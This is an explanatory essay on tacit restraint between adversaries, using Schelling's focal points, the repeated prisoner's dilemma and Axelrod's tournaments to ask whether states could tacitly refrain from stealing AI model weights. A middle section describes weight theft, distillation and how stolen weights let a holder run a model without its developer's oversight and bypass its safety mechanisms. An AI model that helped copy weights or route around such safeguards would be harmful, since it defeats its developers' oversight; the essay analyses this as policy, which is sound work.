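# Tacit bargaining, focal points and reciprocity between adversaries, and whether they could restrain the theft of AI models

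## What is tacit restraint, and why is it hard to keep?

During the Korean War (1950–1953), the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or bomb the vital port area of Pusan. No treaty set these limits, but both sides kept to them through some of the heaviest fighting since 1945. The American economist Thomas Schelling listed them in his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is quoted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). In his account, each side showed the other what limit it had in mind by the way it fought.

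Tacit restraint means holding back from a harm one could do to an adversary, without any agreement, in the expectation that the adversary will also hold back and will respond to a violation. Rivals arrive at such a limit through tacit bargaining, which relies on actions and shared expectations instead of an exchange of offers. A state that spares a target because it cannot reach it, or has no use for hitting it, is not exercising tacit restraint. This makes restraint hard to study, since an outsider sees only an undamaged target. In Korea, it is fairly safe to infer that the United States was holding back, because it had the bombers and the bombs to do more. It is harder to tell how far the other side chose to spare Pusan from air attack and how far American air strength prevented it from attacking.

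In an informal understanding, unlike tacit restraint, governments state their commitment, but they do not make it legally binding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds them under international law. Under US federal regulations, whether a commitment is binding depends on what the parties intended (eCFR, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements*, 2023). A document meant to carry only "political or moral weight", such as the Helsinki Final Act, the East–West declaration of 1975, is not an international agreement. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding, and even an oral agreement can be. Agencies must report important non-binding instruments to Congress, except those that rest on military or intelligence authorities, so an understanding between spy services could go unreported.

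Governments often want a weaker commitment than a treaty. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (2009), the political scientist Charles Lipson argued that treaties make a promise more credible by staking a nation's reputation on it, while informal agreements let leaders avoid a visible pledge and a fight over ratification. With tacit restraint, leaders have no pledge at all to defend at home, but the two sides also have no text to consult when they disagree about what the restraint covers.

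A limit set by treaty may hold for the same reason as an unspoken one. The European states that fought the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, and they did not use gas against each other's armies. Schelling did not think the signatures explained this. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, he treats the Protocol as an agreement that both sides could keep if they chose to, enforced only by the threat of gas in return.

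### Adversaries with interests in common

Restraint between adversaries makes sense when they share some interests. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that most enemies do, because some outcomes would leave both of them worse off than others. He treated pure conflict, in which one side loses whatever the other wins, as a special case that might arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else. A successful workers' strike, for example, does not ruin the employer, and the most successful one may never take place. Schelling used "winning" to mean doing well by one's own values rather than doing better than the other side.

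The idea is easy to accept but hard to keep in mind. In his 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been a defence minister in Britain's post-war Labour government. Strachey had always known that enemies could have common interests, but he had supposed that these were separate from the conflict. The book persuaded him that the two were parts of one structure.

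The Korean War is a strange example of that structure. In late 1951 and early 1952, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet pilots were fighting in the air war over North Korea. The CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved in the war, with more than 150 aircraft flying daily combat missions. Although their airmen were fighting each other, Moscow and Washington both hid the Soviet role for about half a century, without any agreement to do so. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) recounts the episode in a review of a book by the political scientist Austin Carson. Carson attributes the silence to a shared fear of escalation, since open admission would have strengthened the people at home who wanted a wider war. His earlier *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) calls such behaviour "tacit collusion".

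So even bitter enemies can share an interest in restraint. To act on it, they must solve two problems. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a standard model for each.

### Agreeing on where the limit is

Suppose two armies would both rather stop fighting, and the front could settle at either a river or a road. The river leaves army A with more land, and the road leaves army B with more. If they order their troops to different lines, they clash. The payoffs below are the prizes from a coin-guessing game that Schelling tried on volunteers. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

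| | B stops at the river | B stops at the road |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at the river | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A stops at the road | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game, meaning that each side does best by matching what the other does. B would prefer the road, but if B expects A to stop at the river, B's best choice is also the river. Schelling used the term "coordination game" only for cases where the players' interests coincide completely, and called games like this one "mixed-motive" games.

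Neither army has a way to know which line the other has in mind. If each picks at random, they match only half the time and average 1.25 apiece, less than the 2 that either would get by giving in to the other's preference. Thinking harder about the payoffs does not help, because A's best choice depends on what B will choose, which depends on what B expects A to choose, and so on without end. The armies need something outside the payoff table to settle the choice, usually a feature that stands out to both sides, which Schelling called a focal point.

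The river–river outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Both sides stopping at the road is also an equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to depart from it, and the prediction would fail. Once both sides expect either stopping point, neither needs outside enforcement to keep to it.

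### Resisting the gain from crossing it

The trouble with most limits worth having is that they do need some. Let both sides know exactly where the limit lies, and suppose that each could profit by secretly or suddenly crossing it. The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, whose name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other. In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by defecting (here, by violating the limit) whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The standard payoffs are these:

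| | B holds back | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A violates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side that defects while the other holds back gets 5, the temptation. If both hold back, each gets 3, the reward, and if both defect, each gets 1, the punishment. A side that holds back alone gets 0, which game theorists call the sucker's payoff.

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by violating. If B violates, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by violating. A therefore does better by violating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both violate, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Mutual violation is nevertheless the game's only Nash equilibrium. Talking beforehand does not change this if the game is played once, because a promise to hold back does not alter the payoffs.

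Myerson uses a different game, in which two people meet and each decides whether to be friendly or aggressive. Both get 50 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. Someone who is aggressive towards a friendly partner gets 40, and the partner gets nothing. Mutual friendliness is again the best result, but here neither person is tempted to exploit a friendly partner, because doing so gets them 40 instead of 50. A pair who trust each other can stay friendly, and a pair who expect aggression will stay aggressive, and in both cases their expectations are correct. It matters a good deal which game two states are in, because rivals in this one only have to change what they expect of each other, while rivals in a prisoner's dilemma also have to overcome an incentive to exploit each other.

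Restraint is also harder to keep the more each state cares about being ahead of the other. The payoffs in the table count only each side's own gains. Suppose instead that a government cares only about being ahead, so that its payoff is its own number minus its rival's. Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 and mutual defection 1 − 1 = 0, so neither is better than the other. This is Schelling's special case of pure conflict. Most governments presumably sit somewhere in between. If a government subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is still better than mutual defection, but only by 1 (1.5 against 0.5) instead of 2, while the gain from cheating a restrained rival rises from 2 to 3.5.

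### What changes when the game goes on

States usually deal with each other more than once. In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice each round and can base their decisions on what happened before. This offers a way out of the dilemma that a single round does not. If B will hold back only as long as A does, A gets 5 instead of 3 in the round when it breaks the restraint, but 1 instead of 3 in each round afterwards. The best-known case that scholars have explained this way is the quiet stretches of trench warfare on the Western Front in the First World War.

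The later losses outweigh the immediate gain only if the government gives the future enough weight. The discount factor, written δ, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth now, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 today, and the same payoff a round later is worth 2.43. δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. A government that values next year's gains at 95 per cent of this year's, and sees an 80 per cent chance that the relationship will last until then, has a δ of 0.76. An election, a coup or an approaching war can lower δ by making the relationship less likely to last, even if nobody becomes less patient.

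Repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. When δ is high enough, mutual restraint backed by the threat of retaliation becomes a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Endless mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects only violations gains nothing by holding back alone. The rivals therefore face a coordination problem again, in a situation similar to Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression, where both a good and a bad outcome can sustain themselves. To maintain restraint, they have to expect it of each other and agree on which acts would break it.

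The payoffs can also change. China sent its army into Korea in late 1950. In the text that Isegoria reprints, Schelling could find no American breach of the rules that had prompted the intervention. He thought the Chinese acted to stop the United States from conquering the whole peninsula. In the table's terms, the value of one round had jumped. With δ at 0.9, an endless run of 3s is worth 30 today. If the temptation in a single round rises from 5 to 50, a government that has shown restraint for years has good reason to stop, and no threat to withhold future restraint will deter it.

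### What a rival could take from an AI developer

Whether such restraint could protect AI models depends first on what a thief could take. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models secret and sell access over the internet, so customers can send questions and receive answers without getting a copy of the model.

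Weight theft is copying a closed model's weights without permission, whether by hacking or with the help of an insider. Security reviewers rate the protection of weights using a framework from the research institute RAND, which covers both digital and physical routes, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. In distillation, the copier puts large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains a different model on the answers, which requires no break-in. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, says the copier captures the model's reasoning as well as its outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model, which US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing,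 according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

A thief who gets the weights has the original model with all its capabilities, while a distiller gets an imitation, which may be good at what the distiller's questions covered and weaker elsewhere, and still has to pay for training. Either would appeal to a state that wants to narrow a capability gap for less than research would cost. Stolen weights are also attractive because the holder can run the model without the developer's oversight and bypass its safety mechanisms. The Israeli ynet article *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) describes this danger. A distiller works through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse a request or close an account.

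Fear may be as strong a motive for stealing AI models as ambition. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Martin reports no suggestion of stealing them. Still, an intelligence service that sees a foreign model as a danger to its country's infrastructure has an obvious reason to want a copy, if only to learn which flaws the model can find before somebody else exploits them.

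If "violates" is read as "steals", the prisoner's dilemma in the second table may roughly describe weight theft between two states with models of similar value. But a prisoner's dilemma requires both sides to prefer a world in which neither steals to one in which both do. A state that is well behind might prefer mutual theft, because it would gain more from its rival's models than it would lose from the theft of its own.

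## How can rivals settle on a limit without agreeing to it?

Two rivals who would both gain from a limit still need to have the same limit in mind. Schelling took up this problem in the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, starting with people who have no quarrel. A husband and wife lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. Such couples often do meet, because each thinks of a focal point, a place so obvious that the other must have thought of it too, perhaps the lost-and-found counter.

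Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on an informal sample of people who could not consult each other. They won only if their answers matched.

| Task | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Top left | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Name any sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
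| Choose a meeting place on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

Schelling's sample was small, and he called it unscientific, but the answers were far from random. Two people drawn from the heads-or-tails group would have matched about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. Respondents agreed much less often on a sum of money, though they could have written any figure.

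### What makes a point stand out

A focal point has to be both prominent and unique. A couple who lose each other in a store cannot use the lost-and-found counter as a meeting point if the store has three of them. Schelling found the same pattern when he asked people to pick a meeting place on different maps. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and so met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. When the map had many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads.

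Custom and precedent can also single out an answer. Asked to put the letters A, B and C in the same order as two other players, most people wrote them alphabetically. Which answer stands out also depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents mostly chose to meet a stranger in New York at the Grand Central Station information booth, and nearly all of them chose noon. They came from New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that this had affected their choice of station. Two mathematicians lost in an irregularly shaped field might try to meet at its centre of gravity, which would not occur to most people. Schelling thought that finding an answer others would also choose had more to do with imagination than with logic, and that poets might be better at it than logicians.

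### When the two sides want different things

Rivals, unlike the lost couple, disagree about where to meet. To see whether a focal point could still work, Schelling gave his respondents a coin game with the prizes from the river-and-road table above. Heads replaces the river, which A prefers, and tails replaces the road. Sixteen of the 22 people in A's position chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 in B's.

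A randomly drawn pair would both choose heads with probability 16/22 × 15/22, which is 49.6 per cent, and both choose tails with probability 6/22 × 7/22, which is 8.7 per cent. They would therefore match about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Schelling called the result substantially better than random, which seems an overstatement. The gain also went to A, who would average $1.66 on these figures. B would average $1.25, the same as if both players had tossed coins.

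Even so, a B player who chose tails was making a mistake. Given how the A players chose, heads was worth $1.45 on average to B, and tails only $0.82. This is why the disadvantaged side accepts a focal point. It may know that the outcome favours its rival, but without communication it cannot propose another, and failing to match is worse than accepting the less favourable outcome.

More people chose the same answer when the clue was stronger. One version of the letters game paid $3 to the player whose letter came first, $2 to the next and $1 to the last. Of the 16 people with the letter C, 14 wrote A, B, C, even though that order paid them the least. In another game, two players each wrote down a claim on $100, and both got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of the 40 people who played, 36 asked for $50.

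The game closest to war used a map with a river, several roads and two opposing armies. Each commander wanted as much territory as possible but also wanted to avoid a clash, which they could do only by sending their troops to the same line. On one side, 14 of the 22 commanders chose the river, and on the other, 14 of the 23 did. Nearly all of the rest drew lines that nobody else had drawn. The roads were no help, because a commander who decided to stop at a road still had to guess which one.

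From those numbers, two randomly paired commanders would both stop at the river about 39 per cent of the time. That is remarkably often for guesswork, since a map offers countless possible lines, but it would be a poor way to keep the peace, because around three pairs in five would have ended up fighting.

A focal point can also come from one side's words, even if the other side never accepts them. In another game, one player proposed the letter R, the best choice for that player, and the organiser then cut off all communication. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose R, but only five of the eight who made it did. A player can even benefit from being unable to receive messages. Schelling asked respondents to imagine they were parachutists who had to meet, when only one of the two knew where the other had landed. The one who knew nearly always accepted that he would have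 to do all the walking.

### When the two sides can talk

Schelling thought these clues remained powerful even when the parties could speak to each other. He pointed out that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares, or in a division copied from some earlier and irrelevant settlement. When governments argued during the Second World War over how much each should contribute to the United Nations' relief agency, they settled on 1 per cent of national product.

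In most bargains, Schelling argued, there is a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. Anywhere in that range, each side could be pushed a little further, and the other side knows it. A position therefore holds only if neither side expects the other to retreat from it. Schelling summed up the case for such a position as "If not here, where?" A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but if he comes down to 49, his opponent will assume that he will keep conceding. Similarly, an army that has fallen back to a river can be expected to make a stand there, while one that has fallen back a mile beyond it has no obvious place to stop.

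Skill can still matter before the bargaining starts, because whoever chooses which facts the two sides consider may settle the outcome. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without conferring. Most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most switched to an equal split, presumably because income no longer stood out.

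The silent games show that people's expectations can converge on focal points. In 1960, the claim that focal points also influence people who can talk rested mostly on analogy.

### Rivers, borders and poison gas

In war, by this argument, a limit needs to differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree. Schelling's clearest example was poison gas. "No gas" needs no explanation, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. Armies might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer or more useful than a complete ban. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other was following, and a wrong guess at the start could have ruined the chance of any limit.

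Schelling explained the Korean limits in the same way. Using atomic weapons is obviously different from not using them, whereas one size of bomb is not obviously different from a slightly larger one. The Yalu River marked most of the northern border. In Indochina, the United States gave the French equipment but no troops, a limit that an observer could recognise. If it had sent a few thousand soldiers, it would have had trouble convincing anyone that it would not send more.

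An army may stop at a river because it is hard to cross, whatever either side expects. The 38th parallel, where the fighting in Korea came close to settling, is better evidence for Schelling because a line of latitude is not an obstacle. He also argued that a legal border has force in a limited war because of shared expectations, not the law. Both sides expected the Soviet Union to treat a small incursion as a completely new stage of a war, though no law obliged it to.

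The distinctions can work even if they are artificial. In an appendix on nuclear weapons, Schelling accepted that very small nuclear weapons had become physically similar to artillery, but argued that this was irrelevant as long as both sides believed there was a line between the two. Governments could strengthen that belief, for instance by negotiating over nuclear tests, or weaken it by using nuclear explosives to dig canals.

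Schelling said that his analysis gave no new reason to expect rivals to find a limit, only a better idea of where to look for one. The most conspicuous limit may not be the fairest, or even suit either side particularly well.

### Why a small breach matters

Suppose an army crosses a border and stops a mile beyond it. The mile may be worth very little, but if the defenders accept its loss, they have no equally obvious place to insist that the advance end, and the attackers know this. Schelling argued that much of a limit's authority comes from this lack of a good replacement. A breach may leave the two sides with a worse limit or none, and it also gives them a reason to doubt the other limits they have kept so far.

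Myerson uses the same reasoning to explain why states react so strongly to tiny violations of their territory. A weak response could lead other states to expect they can take much more without a fight. But two neighbours may place the border differently. Each then sees its own action as defence and the other's as an attack, so even a small disagreement can do great harm.

Rivals may also disagree about which rule applies to a particular case. Myerson's example is Melos, an Aegean island that Athens attacked during the Peloponnesian War. Other states could have thought Athens was claiming every island in the Aegean, or only those that Ionian Greeks had settled. The Melians, who were Dorians, argued for the narrower claim. The Athenians feared that if they spared Melos, their subject islands would think Athens was growing weaker and revolt, so they destroyed Melos.

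Other limits can survive when one is broken. China's entry into the Korean War ended any understanding that Chinese troops would stay out, but the other limits held.

### Preparing the ground

Since a tacit limit may fail to emerge in the middle of a war, Schelling suggested that adversaries could prepare beforehand by keeping channels of communication open, knowing who would speak for each side if the usual people were dead, and getting used to working with mediators. Even a passing remark might help. If one parachutist says before the plane gets into trouble that he would head for the highest hill, the other will remember it and go there, even if he thought the idea stupid at the time.

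But an adversary may have a reason to refuse such preparations. If the United States was more willing to use nuclear weapons when it believed the war could be kept small, the Soviet Union might have preferred to keep it unsure of that. Planning for restraint can make attacking first seem safer, so a state that wants to deter an attack may avoid discussing limits at all.

### Putting focal points to the test

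Controlled experiments support Schelling when the players' interests coincide. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people free to give any answer with people trying to match a partner. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling's focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), many people who were simply asked to name a year or an English city gave their birth year or home town. When they stood to earn money by matching, most looked for an answer that would work for both people and chose London and 1990, which was then the current year.

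Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, repeated the design with people and with AI language models. Paying people to match raised their rate of agreement, but only to 31 per cent across open-ended questions such as naming a city. Copies of the same language model matched 72 per cent of the time, partly because they gave similar answers even when they weren't trying to match. Pairs of different models matched less often than identical copies. Similarity seems to help people coordinate too. Myerson argues that the shared ideas of justice and authority that let members of one society coordinate can make it harder for them to understand another society's expectations, so rival states may find it harder to coordinate with each other.

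A more serious difficulty arises when the players want different things. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, had players choose between options, one of which had a more conspicuous label. In one version, players imagined being paired with a University of Chicago student and choosing between Chicago skyscrapers. When the payoffs were equal, pairs often chose the same option. When even a minute difference in payoffs gave each player a different preferred option, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match.

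Crawford and colleagues offer level-k thinking as one explanation. Each player imagines a naive opponent who goes for the larger payoff, and responds to that. If both players reason this way, each gives in to the other's supposed preference, and they fail to coordinate. Players who reason as a team do better because they ask which rule would serve them both if both followed it. A conflict of interest makes this harder.

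Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that raising the stakes improved matching when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. Governments with unequal payoffs may therefore not coordinate better than students in an experiment just because they have more at stake. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) tried changing what players knew about the payoffs, with little effect.

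Conflict does less damage in games that look more like bargaining. In an experiment that Andrea Isoni and colleagues published in 2013, players claimed valuable discs on a board and succeeded if no disc had two claimants. Conflict reduced their success, but by less than in the games of Crawford and colleagues. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), who summarize these results in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, went on to ask whether a more conspicuous focal point could make up for the conflict.

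The researchers showed 210 people a picture of a pie with one red slice and some white ones. Players earned money if they picked the same slice. In the games with a conflict of interest, one player earned more if both picked red, and the other earned more if both picked one particular white slice. The researchers made the red slice stand out more by adding white ones, so different groups saw two, three, seven or eleven slices in total. The table gives the chance that two randomly paired players would pick the same slice.

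| Payoffs on the red slice | Payoffs on the particular white slice | Two slices | Eleven slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 58% | 85% |
| 10.1, 10 | 10, 10.1 | 50% | 61% |
| 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 49% | 57% |

With two slices, even a difference of 0.1 reduced the players to chance. With eleven slices they did much better than chance (9 per cent), but still worse than players without a conflict. So Schelling was right that people will often accept an unfavourable focal point if it is conspicuous enough.

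In one game, however, the white slice paid both players 11 and the red slice paid both 10. With two slices, 93 per cent of pairs would have matched, nearly always on the white one, but with eleven slices only 59 per cent would have, because the red slice drew some players away from an outcome that was better for both.

Experience also helped. In a second experiment by Rojo Arjona and colleagues, 98 people saw all four kinds of pie and chose red more often than players who had seen only one kind. In the two-slice game with payoffs of 15 and 6, 66 per cent of them chose red, compared with 54 per cent of the others. The researchers think players who grasped the idea in the easy cases applied it to the hard ones. If so, rivals that have already observed one tacit limit might find it easier to recognise another.

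A 2014 study by Isoni and colleagues, described in an American Economic Association article, tested Schelling's claim that focal points still matter when people can bargain openly. Two players had 90 seconds to divide a set of discs, each worth some money, and could see and react to each other's claims. If both were still claiming the same disc at the end, neither got anything. The discs' positions on the board had no bearing on the rules, but the researchers sometimes placed the more valuable ones nearer to one player. In many games, both players claimed the best disc until one gave up just before time ran out. In one lopsided layout, the favoured player earned 10 per cent more on average over 72 matches. The effect was modest and did not appear in every layout.

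Robert Sugden, one of the experimenters, suggested to the Association that something similar may have kept the superpowers from fighting each other. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba in 1962, perhaps because each accepted the other's claim to its own neighbourhood. The local balance of military power would explain both cases at least as well as this interpretation.

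States have some advantages over the subjects of these experiments, most of whom made a single choice without communicating. Their armies can watch where the other side stops and usually have more than one chance to adjust.

### Could the payoffs alone decide?

Schelling's account made some game theorists uneasy. If the choice between two equilibria can depend on the colour of a slice or the course of a river, nobody can predict it from the players' interests. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs. Myerson recounts that Harsanyi and the German economist Reinhard Selten spent years looking for a natural rule that would use only the payoffs to pick out a single equilibrium in every game. They published their theory in 1988.

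Heads and tails have identical payoffs, so players who considered only payoffs would have no reason to favour either and would match half the time. Ballestero and colleagues show that, in general, players who ignore labels and behave alike can only choose at random, so with *n* options they match once in *n* attempts. Schelling's respondents did much better because they paid attention to the labels, which the theory excludes.

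Treating the sides alike works no better when their interests differ. In the river-and-road game, only one equilibrium favours neither army, and in it each chooses its preferred line with probability 0.6. They then choose the same line 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 that either would get by giving way.

Harsanyi had claimed that two rational bargainers in the same position would expect equal shares. Schelling replied in the appendices to *The Strategy of Conflict*, long before Harsanyi and Selten finished their work. He imagined two people dividing $100 who both confidently expect one to get $80 and the other $20. Each is right about what the other expects. An outsider may wonder how they arrived at this, but can't point to a mistake either has made. Equal division is one possible clue among many, and it is attractive when nothing else stands out.

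Myerson also reports a second reply from Schelling, that any theorist's rule for choosing an equilibrium would sustain itself once everybody accepted it, and so would a rival theorist's rule. By that reasoning, Harsanyi and Selten's theory would succeed by becoming a focal point itself. Myerson compares their project to a political one, since much of what leaders do is tell people which equilibrium to expect.

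Schelling's side of the argument is more convincing, but if he is right, focal points are hard to predict. He compared working one out by analysis to using a computer to find out whether a joke is funny. It is easy to say that a river was the obvious line once two armies have stopped there. The experiments are valuable because the researchers had to decide beforehand which option would stand out. Anyone who proposes a focal limit on taking AI models should also have to say in advance which limit would stand out.

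### What a focal point cannot do

The players in Schelling's matching games need no enforcement, but only because of the payoffs he chose. In Myerson's game of friendliness and aggression, a trusted outsider can change what the players do by suggesting that both be friendly. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same suggestion has no effect because both players are still tempted to violate it.

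Two governments could therefore agree completely on where a limit lies and still break it. An army that could cross the river at night and take the far bank before the defenders woke would still know that the river was the line. It would need another reason to stay on its own side, most likely what the defenders would do in the following weeks.

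## When does repeated dealing make restraint pay?

The army at the river has to weigh what it would gain in one night by breaking the limit against what it would lose in the weeks that follow. That loss depends on how the defenders respond. Under the harshest response, which is also the easiest to work out, each side keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then breaks it in every round for ever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger.

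Against such an opponent, a side that holds back gets R in every round, and an endless run of R is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A side that violates gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A government with a δ of 0.76, as in the earlier example, would value restraint at 12.5 and violation at about 8.2. If the approach of war cut its δ to 0.4, restraint would be worth 5 and violation about 5.7, so even the threat of permanent punishment would not deter it from violating.

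### A milder threat

Permanent punishment also hurts the punisher, who gives up all future mutual restraint over a single violation. Tit for tat is milder. A player who uses it holds back in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move, so relations can recover.

That gives a violator a new option, which is to cross the line, hold back during one round of retaliation, and then cross it again. Its payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds it gets T + δS, when it could have had R + δR by holding back. Restraint therefore pays only if

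δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. At a δ of 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and constant violation 6.5, but alternating is worth 7.8.

Tit for tat has another weakness. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that it is not "subgame perfect", meaning that in some situations a player would do better not to follow it. If B violates once and both sides keep copying each other, they will take turns retaliating. If δ is above 2/3, A would do better to overlook the first violation, for the same reason that restraint paid in the first place. B may guess this and doubt the threat. Permanent punishment is more credible in this narrow sense, because neither side gains by holding back alone once both expect endless violation, although both would have good reason to call it off.

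### Too many stable outcomes

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides full restraint. According to the folk theorem, if players value the future enough, almost any average result possible in the game can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P. Suppose A violates in every third round and B never does. A averages 3.67 and B averages 2. B may put up with this indefinitely if it expects any resistance to lead to permanent hostility, in which it would average 1.

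Permanent hostility also remains an equilibrium, however patient the two sides are. The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Even patient rivals therefore need a focal point to settle on one of them.

### Axelrod's tournaments

A theory that permits so many outcomes is little help to a player choosing a strategy. To find out which strategies do well, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a contest between computer programs, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1980). Most of the entrants were experts in game theory. Fourteen programs played the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs against each other, against copies of themselves and against a program that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the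 effect of luck (Tesfatsion 2003, *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*). Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won.

Tit for tat won again in a second tournament, which Axelrod (1980) reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 62 entrants could all learn from the first tournament. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) explains that the matches varied in length, unlike those in the first.

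In a summary of his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod identified four traits that tended to make a program successful. Such a program did not start trouble, responded when the other side did, forgave after responding, and behaved clearly enough for the other side to adapt. The value of a quick response surprised him because he had begun the project believing that one should be slow to anger. He found that the longer a violation went unanswered, the more likely the other player was to conclude that violations were worthwhile.

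Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never violates more often than the other side does. It won on its total score, by doing well with many partners, so its success depended on who those partners were. The table shows how much they matter in a small tournament of three programs. It gives each program's score over 200 moves against each of the three, including a copy of itself.

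| Program | Against tit for tat | Against always hold back | Against always violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 600 | 600 | 199 | 1,399 |
| Always hold back | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Always violate | 204 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,404 |

The constant violator wins by five points because it has someone to exploit. If a second tit-for-tat player joined, both tit-for-tat players would score 1,999 and the violator 1,608.

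The mix of strategies affects the result in larger tournaments too. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* reports a much bigger tournament that included every strategy available to the researchers. Tit for tat did not win, and the highest-placed strategy from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen were sophisticated strategies trained by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

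No strategy can be best against every opponent, because a player must make its first move without knowing which kind of opponent it faces. It does best to violate from the first move against an opponent that always violates, but to hold back from the first move against one that punishes any violation forever.

Axelrod also assumed a long future in his contests. Dal Bó and Fréchette put the chance of another move in the second tournament at 0.99654, far above either threshold. The tournaments are evidence about how to behave when the future matters a great deal, but they don't show how often it matters that much to states.

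### What moves the threshold

Whether restraint pays depends on the payoffs as well as on δ. The table shows how changing one number changes the threshold under permanent punishment.

| Situation | T | R | P | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payoffs | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Restraint is worth more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Retaliation hurts less | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Violation gains more | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.78 |
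| A very large prize appears | 50 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 |

Mutual vulnerability supports restraint by lowering P. The less each side can hurt the other, the closer P comes to R, and when P equals R the threshold is 1, which no government's δ will reach. Each side has its own inequality, and a limit is safe only if both inequalities hold. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) relays the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that anyone who sees two states in conflict should first ask whether one of them simply prefers the conflict. If one does, repetition cannot support restraint.

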